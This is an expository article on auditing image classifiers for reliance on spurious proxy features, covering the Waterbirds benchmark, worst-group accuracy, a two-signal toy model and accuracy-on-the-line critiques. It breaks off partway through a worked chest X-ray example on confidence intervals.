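# Auditing deployed image classifiers for reliance on spurious proxy features

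## Proxy features, the Waterbirds benchmark and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Almost all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer collects labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Because nobody writes the rule for telling the birds apart, training may produce one that fits the pictures but isn't the one the developer wanted.

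Grass in photographs of cows is the standard example of a proxy feature, also called a "spurious feature" or "shortcut". It predicts the label in the training data because most photographs of cows also show grass, but it is not part of the cow. The cow's shape is a core feature, a property of the image that belongs to the object the classifier is supposed to recognise. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that label cows on grass correctly but fail on a cow standing on a beach.

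Auditors examine a finished classifier, either their own or someone else's, to learn how it behaves and why, including whether its answers depend on proxies. Much of the research on that problem uses a single artificial collection of bird pictures, Waterbirds, and a single metric, worst-group accuracy.

### Why training picks up proxies

Standard training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average error over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

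$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;\, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the network's answer moves further from the label. The formula does not distinguish between the parts of an image, so the network can use anything in the picture that lowers the average penalty.

Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned their locations instead of their appearance. At least three rules fitted the training images, based on shape, location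 or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule a person would pick. Which rule the network learned depended partly on its design. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned the location rule.

When several rules fit the training data, networks tend to learn the easiest one. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that models use a proxy if it is simpler than the intended rule, and tend to use the simplest of several equally informative proxies. Blue water is presumably easier to learn than the shape of a bill. More data does not obviously help, because cows are usually on grass and a dataset a hundred times larger will contain the same correlation.

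### Correlation, reliance and harm

Three claims often run together in discussions of proxies, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

The correlation between a proxy and the label is a property of a set of images. Anyone who has the images and can see the proxy in them can establish the correlation by counting, without running the classifier.

A classifier relies on a proxy feature if its output changes when the proxy changes and the core features stay the same. A proxy can correlate with the label without the classifier relying on it. Bell and colleagues give an example in a footnote, using a dataset of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label. A model that takes only greyscale input cannot use the colour, however strong the correlation.

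The harm from a classifier's reliance on a proxy feature depends on where people use the classifier, so finding the reliance does not show how much harm it causes, or to whom. A camera above a lake will photograph waterbirds against water nearly every time, and a classifier that relies on water may work well there for years. In a meadow where ducks nest, the same classifier starts to miss them. Some use of context is reasonable. People also recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, although, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, their performance drops much less than that of networks when those surroundings are missing.

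A disparity, meaning any difference in accuracy between sets of images, may come from reliance on a proxy, but it may also come from blurred pictures, wrong labels or a kind of bird that is hard to recognise. A disparity alone therefore does not show that a classifier relies on a proxy.

### The construction of Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled the proxy. They started with CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs with a pixel-level outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from the Places dataset. The water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes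 were bamboo and broadleaf forests.

In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The other 5% of each appear on the opposite scene. A group is all the images that share one label and one value of the proxy, which here is the scene, so there are four groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the group sizes below. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier with standard training, as *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reported it.

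| Group | Training images | Validation images | Test images | Accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 96.3% |

(Hill and colleagues print 2,225 for the two landbird test groups. That looks like a slip, since Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give a test total of 5,794, which requires 2,255.)

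The validation set, which developers use to choose settings, and the test set have a quite different mix of images from the training set. In both, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to estimate accuracy reliably. They state that they could do this only because they were constructing the images.

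A rule that used only the scene would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, and get the other 240 wrong. Even a classifier that made good use of the bird's appearance would have reason to use the scene too. Waterbirds outnumber landbirds by 5.7 to 1 among training images with a water scene, and landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 among those with a land scene. If the bird's appearance is independent of the scene once the label is fixed, which the pasting should more or less ensure, then the most accurate guess for a bird in a forest is "landbird" unless its appearance is more than 62 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. A clear photograph of a pelican would meet that condition, but one of a small dark bird seen from behind may well not. A proxy can therefore be partly informative, and because using it is correct on data with these proportions,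 one cannot call every use of it a defect of training.

### Worst-group accuracy

For a classifier $f$ and a group $g$ with $n_g$ test images, the accuracy on the group is the share of those images that $f$ labels correctly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these shares:

$$\text{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{WGA} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g$$

The classifier in the table has group accuracies of 99.3%, 73.3%, 72.6% and 96.3%, so its worst-group accuracy is 72.6%, for waterbirds on land. Liu and colleagues report this alongside an average accuracy of 97.3%, and the two figures are now often used to introduce the subject.

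The average needs a little care, because it is not the share of test images that the classifier gets right. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the convention of weighting each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the *training* set, and the published 97.3% follows it:

$$0.730 \times 99.3 + 0.038 \times 73.3 + 0.012 \times 72.6 + 0.220 \times 96.3 \approx 97.3$$

Weighting every test image equally instead gives the same classifier an average accuracy of about 85.9%. Both figures are valid, but the first estimates performance when the groups appear in their training proportions, and the second when the scene carries no information about the bird. A good part of the large gap between average and worst-group accuracy comes from using the training proportions. The rule that used only the scene would average 95% under those proportions, with a worst-group accuracy of zero.

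In this example, comparing accuracy within each label suggests that the classifier relies on the background. Accuracy on landbirds falls 26 percentage points when the scene changes from land to water, and accuracy on waterbirds falls nearly 24 points when it changes from water to land. Worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show these drops.

Worst-group accuracy also varies with how the network is trained, so the 72.6% figure is not fixed. With standard training and ResNet-50, a common network design, Sagawa and colleagues had earlier obtained the same 97.3% average but 60.0% on the worst group. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, the average fell to 95.7% and the worst group to 21.3%. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%. These results all came from the same images, and most people would call the averages good. The 60.0% network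 had also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy measured on the training images would have been 100%.

Researchers use the benchmark mainly to compare remedies. Group-reweighted training gives more weight to errors on images from small groups, so that each group contributes a similar amount to the average loss. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues studied, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Many of the same papers also report results on CelebA, a collection of real celebrity portraits in which the label is blond or not blond and the proxy is gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. With standard training on CelebA, Liu and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy on average and 47.2% on blond men.

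Worst-group accuracy under standard training has changed less than one might expect since the 2019 and 2021 figures. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, report 62.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group for standard training and 90.6% for GroupDRO. Their own method, which gives more weight to training images that resemble a small reference set from the rare groups, reaches 90.9%. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists 91.6% for GroupDRO and 92.3% for last-layer retraining. Last-layer retraining keeps a trained network and refits only its final layer, here on a held-out set with equal numbers from every group.

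A newer, more broadly trained model does not close the gap by itself. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, which other researchers had trained on large numbers of captioned pictures. Without any training on Waterbirds, both scored about 51% on the worst group. Standard fine-tuning on the benchmark's images raised their scores to 72.6% and 70.3%. Training the models on birds pasted onto many random scenes before fine-tuning raised the scores to 92.1% and 93.2%.

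The best worst-group accuracies are now a little above 90%, and they come from methods that use some knowledge of the proxy. I would not read much into differences of a point or two between these methods, because *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 82.2% for GroupDRO, nine points below the figure reported elsewhere for the same method on the same benchmark. The gains also come with lower average accuracy, which drops from 97.3% with standard training to 92.7% with GroupDRO in the comparison by Jo and colleagues. They also depend on reasonably accurate labels. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%.

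### From the benchmark to a classifier in use

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses Waterbirds to illustrate a licensing scheme in which developers must supply statistical evidence that their predictions do not rely on the background. The benchmark provides much that a real deployment lacks, which matters when using it as a model for regulation.

Waterbirds users know in advance that the background is the only proxy planted in the dataset, but nobody has such a guarantee for a collection of real photographs. Approximate knowledge of the proxy can still be useful. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues gave GroupDRO "wearing lipstick" instead of gender, together with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the true attribute and 37.8% under standard training. This is encouraging,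 but someone still had to identify lipstick as a substitute, and the researchers needed the gender labels to compute the score.

Waterbirds also records the value of the proxy for every image. In a deployment, someone has to label the proxy in each image by hand or build a second classifier to do it. The proxy in Waterbirds has only two values, land and water, which keeps the number of groups at four. This is a slight simplification, because Jo and colleagues found images whose scene contains patches of both. Proxies such as the colour of the light or the sharpness of a scan vary by degree, so the groups depend on where the auditor sets the cutoffs.

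Rare combinations are also hard to collect. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land in its training set and 642 in its test set, but in a sample from ordinary use they would be as scarce as in the training set, or scarcer. CelebA, where nobody could manufacture extra portraits, has 180 blond men in its test set of nearly 20,000. Some combinations may never turn up, and many remedies need them for training. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy falls from 82.2% to 27.6% when the training set has no rare combinations. Zaazou and Thomas's method stays above 90% under that condition, but it uses cut-outs of birds and the knowledge that the background is the proxy.

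Zaazou and Thomas's method works because a bird and its background occupy different pixels, so an auditor can replace the forest with a lake without changing the bird. This separation is the least typical property of Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas say their approach would not work on CelebA, where the proxy is part of the person whose hair the classifier is judging. Medical proxies vary in how separable they are, from a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to scanner differences that affect the whole image. This variation may help explain why methods that do well on Waterbirds can do badly on other benchmarks.

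The tests an auditor can run on a deployed classifier depend on their access. An outside researcher or a customer may only be able to submit pictures and read the labels, perhaps with a confidence score. If they have a proxy in mind, they can edit a picture to add or remove it and see whether the label changes. Someone who also has the model weights can examine the network's internal calculations, or refit its last layer and see what improves. With the training data, an auditor can count how often a suspected proxy accompanies a label, but this establishes only correlation. Measuring accuracy under real conditions requires labelled cases from use, such as scans with a later confirmed diagnosis. Auditors may have any combination of these. A hospital that bought a product may have thousands of labelled cases but no weights, while the maker has the weights and the training data but few cases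 from that hospital.

None of the four includes a record of the proxy. Yang and colleagues, who compared twenty training methods, distinguish settings in which the proxy's values are known for both the training and validation images, for the validation images only, or for neither. They call the last setting the hardest and most realistic. In it, methods that work on groups can use only the labels to define them. If an auditor had plenty of correctly labelled cases in the same proportions as the training data, but no record of the background, the classifier in the table above with 72.6% worst-group accuracy would appear to be 98.0% accurate on landbirds and 95.1% accurate on waterbirds.

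## What a worst-group score proves in theory

Even if an auditor has a complete record of the proxy and can compute a worst-group score, that score doesn't measure reliance. A small model with two signals and invented numbers shows how much the score and reliance can differ.

### Two signals and two classifiers

Let the label $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The classifier receives two numbers instead of a picture: a core signal $c$ that summarizes the bird's appearance and a proxy signal $s$ for the background.

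$$c = 1.5\,y + \text{noise}, \qquad s = b + \text{noise}$$

Here $b$ is +1 for water and −1 for land, and each noise term is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy agrees with the label when $b = y$ and conflicts with it when $b = -y$.

A classifier that gives the core signal a weight of 1 and the proxy signal a weight of $w$ answers "waterbird" whenever $c + ws$ is above zero. Its accuracy in the two cases is

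$$\text{Acc}_{\text{agree}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5 + w}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}\right), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{conflict}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5 - w}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The numerator is the average push towards the right answer, and the denominator is the spread of the combined noise.

With $w = 0.5$ the classifier gets 96.3% right where proxy and label agree and 81.4% where they conflict. With $w = 0$ it uses only the core signal and gets 93.3% in both cases. The proxy user's average therefore depends on the share $p$ of images in which the proxy agrees with the label, and it beats the core-only classifier when

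$$p > \frac{93.3 - 81.4}{96.3 - 81.4} \approx 0.80$$

The table gives average accuracies at four levels of agreement, with a third classifier that uses the proxy more lightly.

| Weight on the proxy | 95% agreement | 85% agreement | 50% agreement | 5% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 0.25 | 95.2% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 89.1% |
| 0.5 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 82.2% |

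If a developer trains at 95% agreement and then tests on new data with 85% agreement, the classifier that relies more on the proxy loses 1.5 points of accuracy but still beats the one that ignores the proxy. Anyone choosing between those two on the new data would pick the one that uses the proxy, which is the right choice for those images. The classifier that relies less on the proxy is even harder to detect, because it remains more accurate than the one that ignores the proxy until agreement falls below about 68%.

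*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows that standard training can rely on a proxy even without the heavy noise that the model puts in the core signal. It analyses deliberately easy tasks and identifies two imbalances in the training data, one geometric and one statistical, either of which guarantees this reliance. In the tasks it covers, the reliance disappears when neither imbalance is present.

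### The same score with and without reliance

In the two-signal model, we can measure reliance directly by switching each image's background and keeping everything else fixed, including the noise. For the classifier with $w = 0.5$, this changes 14.9% of the answers. That equals the gap between its two accuracies, 96.3% and 81.4%, because moving the background towards the label never turns a right answer into a wrong one here. More generally, if the core features have the same distribution in two groups with the same label, the accuracy gap between the groups is at most the share of answers that the proxy changes, so the gap is a lower bound on reliance. A worst-group score alone gives no such bound, and neither does a gap between groups whose core features are distributed differently.

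The images in which proxy and label conflict might also be blurred, for example because ducks in woodland tend to be photographed in poor light. If the blur lowers the mean of the core signal from 1.5 to 0.9, the core-only classifier's accuracy on those images is $\Phi(0.9)$, or 81.6%, almost the same as the proxy user's. The core-only classifier ignores the background completely, so an auditor who read its worst-group score as a measure of reliance would ask the developer to correct a problem that doesn't exist.

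An incomplete test can lead to the opposite mistake, in which a classifier that relies on the proxy gets a high worst-group score. If every group the auditor tests contains only images in which the proxy agrees with the label, the proxy user scores 96.3% in each group, so its worst-group score is also 96.3%, higher than the core-only classifier's 93.3%. Dividing the images by sex, age and camera model doesn't help if none of the resulting groups includes images in which the proxy and the label disagree.

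| Classifier and test images | Worst-group accuracy | Answers that change with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy user, all combinations tested | 81.4% | 14.9% |
| Core only, all combinations tested | 93.3% | 0% |
| Core only, conflicting images blurred | 81.6% | 0% |
| Proxy user, no conflicting images tested | 96.3% | 14.9% |

A worst-group score does prove something else. Leaving sampling error aside, accuracy on any mixture of the tested groups is at least as high as accuracy on the worst of them:

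$$\sum_g q_g\,\text{Acc}_g \;\ge\; \min_g \text{Acc}_g \qquad \text{for any shares } q_g \ge 0 \text{ that sum to } 1$$

A classifier with 90% accuracy on its worst group will keep an overall accuracy of at least 90% however the proportions of the groups change, as long as the distribution of images within each group stays the same. This guarantee is useful to a buyer who worries that ducks will appear in meadows more often than in the training data. It covers only the groups the auditor tested, and it holds whether or not the classifier relies on spurious features.

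### When a shift exposes a proxy user

Instead of using groups, many researchers train a classifier on data from some places and test it on data from another, such as a different hospital or a camera in a different forest. They hope the distribution shift will expose any proxies. The 85% column shows how this can fail.

According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a shift is a proper test only if the correlation between proxy and label reverses in the new data or the proxy's signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on proxies. It calls a dataset misspecified if the dataset is meant to test robustness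 to proxies but its shift leaves the useful correlations intact.

A version of the condition for the two-signal model is easy to write down. Let the proxy signal in the shifted data have mean $m'y$ and noise with spread $\sigma'$, where the values in training were close to $m' = 1$ and $\sigma' = 1$. The classifier that uses the proxy then does worse than the core-only classifier exactly when

$$\frac{1.5 + w\,m'}{\sqrt{1 + w^2 \sigma'^2}} \;<\; 1.5$$

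For $w = 0.5$, a full reversal ($m' = -1$) easily meets the condition. A proxy that keeps its original direction also meets it if its strength falls below about $m' = 0.35$, because the proxy then adds more noise than information. A noisier proxy has the same effect if the spread of its noise rises above about 1.76. Halving the proxy's strength is not enough, since the classifier that uses the proxy still scores 94.1%, compared with 93.3% for the one that doesn't.

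The condition compares two classifiers, so a drop in one classifier's accuracy after a shift doesn't show whether the condition holds. The new images may be harder for any classifier, and a classifier that relies on the proxy can lose accuracy and still be more accurate than the other.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example of a shift that meets the condition. It uses ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the proxy. Colour predicts the label in the same direction in two parts of the dataset (+90% and +80%) and in the opposite direction in the third (−90%). The baseline methods kept high accuracy in the first two parts and did badly in the third. The worst accuracy remained far below the median when the researchers added another part with the usual direction (+70%), but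 came much closer to the median when they instead added a part with the reversed direction (−80%).

### Accuracy on the line

An auditor who doesn't know the proxy can't measure $m'$. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues propose a sign that an auditor can look for without knowing the proxy, by comparing many models.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted each model's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many datasets, the points lay close to a rising line across network designs, training settings and amounts of training data. The pattern was clear for variants of the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. It was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images where the shifted data come from a different hospital.

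In symbols, a set of models has this property if there are a slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$ such that every model $f$ satisfies

$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f))\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 60% to 61%. A positive $a$ gives accuracy on the line, meaning that models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. If $a$ is negative, models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data.

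Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues show that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets their conditions for testing reliance on proxies. A dataset that still displays this pattern probably doesn't meet those conditions, so on their account the pattern is little evidence of whether the models rely on proxies. Researchers have often found it reassuring, reasoning that if proxies were doing much damage, the models that gained most from them on familiar data would lose most after the shift.

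In the table above, the heavy proxy user scores highest at 95% agreement, followed by the light proxy user and then the core-only classifier. The order is reversed at 50% and at 5%. At 85%, both proxy users still score higher than the core-only classifier, so scores at 85% mostly rise with scores at 95%, although the light user now scores higher than the heavy one.

The argument works only if the models differ in how much they use the proxy. Suppose three models all give the proxy a weight of 0.5 but differ in how well they recognize the bird, with core signals of strength 1, 1.5 and 2. When the images change from ones in which the proxy always agrees to ones in which it always conflicts, accuracy falls from 91.0% to 67.3% for the weakest model, from 96.3% to 81.4% for the middle one and from 98.7% to 91.0% for the strongest. On the stretched scale, the three points lie on a straight rising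 line, even though every model relies on the proxy and the shift reverses it completely.

Something similar happens with real networks on Waterbirds. In the three runs of standard training by Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group accuracy was higher when average accuracy was higher, as it would be if Waterbirds had accuracy on the line even with the worst group as the shifted data. GroupDRO breaks this pattern by lowering average accuracy and raising worst-group accuracy. A rising line is therefore weak evidence about a dataset unless the models include some trained to avoid the proxy, or some that differ in their use of it for other reasons.

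The absence of a line doesn't show that a classifier relies on a proxy either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features (those that carry no useful information about the label) can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy before and after a shift negative. They also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error after a shift under these conditions. The negative correlation doesn't require proxies, though they can contribute by crowding out the core features.

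### Which benchmarks meet the conditions

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues examined leading shift datasets and found that most still display accuracy on the line. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), identifies the sources as DomainBed and WILDS, the two collections researchers most often use to compare methods for handling shifts. The finding offers an explanation for why standard training often does as well on these datasets as methods built to resist proxies, a result that has long embarrassed the field. If the proxies still predict the labels in the test data, a method gains no accuracy by ignoring them.

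The few datasets that pass tend to include outside events that change the relation between proxy and label. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call these events natural interventions and give a pandemic as an example. ColoredMNIST passes by construction when the test split is the one that reverses the relation between color and label.

The same Waterbirds test set can reveal or hide a classifier's reliance on the background, depending on the score. The usual average keeps the training proportions, so the background agrees with the label 95% of the time in both training and testing, and there is no shift. Weighting every test image equally lowers agreement to 50%, and in the worst group the background always conflicts with the label. In the two-signal model, a classifier that relies heavily on the proxy loses its advantage over the core-only classifier when agreement falls to 80%. The usual average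 would therefore hide its reliance, while the other two scores would rank it below the core-only classifier.

The result for a dataset can also depend on which models the researchers train. Miller and colleagues counted Camelyon17 among their weaker cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 for 944 models with one hospital as the shifted data, although the correlation between the models' ranks was only 0.81. The paper also cites earlier work in which a more varied selection of models produced patterns other than a rising line on some real datasets.

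One could reasonably object to the word "misspecified". If proxies keep working when the data moves from one real hospital to another, perhaps they aren't spurious in any sense that matters, and the benchmark correctly shows that using them improves accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues discuss this view and reply that some correlations, such as those between occupation and gender, persist everywhere because the same historical bias is everywhere. A model that uses them will have good average accuracy in each new place but fail the same people each time. Both points seem right to me as far as they go. A dataset with accuracy on the line may predict average performance at the next hospital well and still be useless as a test of reliance on proxies.

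Even predicting performance becomes harder when the proxy's relation to the label changes. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted images without using their labels. The algorithms fail on datasets whose groups combine a label with a strongly correlated proxy. But when the researchers divided PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by object category alone, five of the algorithms ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the category.

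### Searching for subsets where the line reverses

Models that are more accurate on the original data may also be more accurate on a shifted dataset overall, yet less accurate on some of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues built a procedure called OODSelect to look for such images ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, the usual term for shifted data).

For each dataset, they train between 710 and 4,200 models on the same familiar data, varying the models' designs, starting weights and settings. They run every model on every shifted image and record the results in a table $Z$, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ labels image $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Then, for a chosen size $S$, they look for a subset of $S$ shifted images on which the models' accuracies correlate as negatively as possible with their accuracies on familiar data.

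Trying every subset is out of the question, so they give each image a selection value $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjust all the values gradually to minimise

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\, \text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{shifted}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models, computed on the stretched accuracy scale. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the total close to the chosen size. The search uses 60% of the models, the choice of settings uses another 20%, and the reported correlation comes from the remaining 20%.

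The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, their threshold for calling the line reversed. The shares are recalculated from the image counts.

| Dataset | Shifted data | Shifted images | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, finding or no finding | New hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | New hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
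| Camelyon, hospital 4 | New hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS, everyday objects | New photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife | New camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, objects | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| CivilComments (text) | New demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |

On the full chest X-ray set, the correlation is 0.85. On selected subsets, it is −0.99 with 30,000 images, −0.46 with 55,000 and about zero with 60,000. In Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures. The images left out include centred bobcats in daylight, like those in the training data.

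Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the rising line is often an artifact of pooling dissimilar images, but in the conference abstract they wrote that it can be. The results support the abstract's wording better, because only one of the seven datasets has a reversed subset covering more than half of its shifted data.

### Whether the search could manufacture the subsets

The procedure searches an enormous number of subsets for the pattern it reports, so its results warrant some suspicion. Testing on held-out models partly addresses this concern. If the search had only relied on accidental features of particular models, the reversal should vanish with new ones, but it doesn't. The reversal is weaker but still present when the models used for the search and those used for the test have entirely different designs.

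However, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues held out models, not images. OODSelect returns a list of selected images but no rule for finding similar ones in a new collection. The results on held-out models show that the reversal on those images is real for models trained on that data. They don't show that a proxy causes it, and a simple example produces the same result without one.

Suppose that 1,000 images in a two-class dataset have the wrong label. A model that recognises the true content 80% of the time scores 20% on them, and a better model that recognises it 90% of the time scores 10%. Now add 9,000 easy images that every model gets right. On the combined 10,000, the weaker model scores 92% and the better one 91%. Models of intermediate quality fall between them, so the correlation between model quality and score is close to −1, and it would also appear in held-out models. Adding easy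 images barely changes the correlation because it measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is.

Padding inflates the subsets even when a proxy is responsible. In the two-signal model, suppose the signals agree on 85% of the shifted images and conflict on the other 15%. The core-only classifier beats the one that relies heavily on the proxy on any subset with less than about 80% agreement. We can therefore take all the conflicting images and add agreeing ones until the agreeing images make up just under that share of the subset. This reversed subset contains about 74% of the data, so the 77% for chest X-rays doesn't mean that a proxy misleads models on three quarters of the patients.

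Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out difficult or mislabelled images. They selected the images that the most models got wrong and found correlations near zero, which they take as evidence that OODSelect finds something other than difficulty. But a correlation near zero is almost inevitable for small subsets, because when nearly every model fails on an image, there is little variation left to correlate with anything. For somewhat larger subsets, the control correlation sometimes turns negative too, reaching −0.44 for 7,500 chest X-rays and −0.51 for 500 images from Camelyon's hospital 5. Difficulty or bad labels may well account for part of the effect.

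Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that their conclusions don't change when they rank the models instead of using their exact accuracies, which would guard against a few unusual models driving the result. That holds for the chest X-rays but not for the selected subsets of 500 to 2,500 images from hospital 5, where the ordinary correlation runs from −0.61 to −0.87 and the rank correlation is positive, between 0.26 and 0.36. The search can also miss reversed subsets. At hospital 4 it found strongly reversed subsets of 1,000 and 5,000 images but none of 2,500, so an unsuccessful search is not much evidence that no such subset exists.

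A feature shared by the selected images would be better evidence of a proxy, but the results here are weak. The chest X-ray subset contains more patients with a category of pleural conditions (68%, compared with 61% in the full set), and there are statistically significant differences in sex, race and the presence of support devices. These differences show that the selection isn't random, but not which feature the models used. For the photograph collections, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. One suggestion for VLCS, a collection of everyday objects, was that the selected images were X-rays. The researchers acknowledge that this approach did not give consistent results.

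One result from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues counts somewhat against the mislabelling explanation. They tested vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures and had no specific training on the familiar data, and found positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Better vision-language models should also give predictions that differ from wrong labels, so mislabelling alone would tend to lower their correlation too. The added images could hide that effect, though, because images that are easy for the trained models needn't be easy for vision-language models. The researchers also warn against reading the result as robustness, since some of the datasets may have been in the vision-language models' training data.

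A stronger test would divide the images as well as the models. Researchers could run the search on one half of the images, name a property the selected images share, and check whether the line also reverses for images in the other half that have this property. Running OODSelect on artificial data with label errors but no proxy would show how large a reversed subset the search can produce when there is no proxy to find.

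*Why It's Critical to Move Beyond Overly Aggregated Machine Learning Metrics*, an article from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, suggests that a hospital could improve a model for its own setting by using the subsets of data on which it performs poorly. A hospital that has bought a single finished classifier can't find these subsets with OODSelect, because the method relies on a correlation across hundreds of models trained on the same data. The hospital could test its classifier on a published subset from a similar collection, but low accuracy there might again come from a proxy, poor images or wrong labels.

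## Estimating worst-group accuracy from deployment data

Suppose a hospital has bought a classifier that flags chest films showing a collapsed lung, and wants to estimate the classifier's worst-group accuracy. The hospital and its numbers are invented, but researchers have found real classifiers that rely on the same proxy, the chest drain. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so it appears mostly on films of patients already diagnosed with one.

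The hospital has 10,000 films. A collapsed lung appears on 200 of them, and 40 of these show no drain. The classifier flags 152 of the 160 collapsed lungs with a drain and 28 of the 40 without one. Its sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs it flags, is therefore 95% with a drain and 70% without. It also wrongly flags 300 of the 9,800 films that show no collapse. Overall, it classifies 96.8% of the films correctly, and it would still classify 96.5% correctly if it missed all 40 collapsed lungs without a drain.

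### What 40 films can show

Another 40 films from the same hospital would probably give a figure other than 70%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The simplest version, the Wald interval, for a measured share $\hat p$ of $n$ images is

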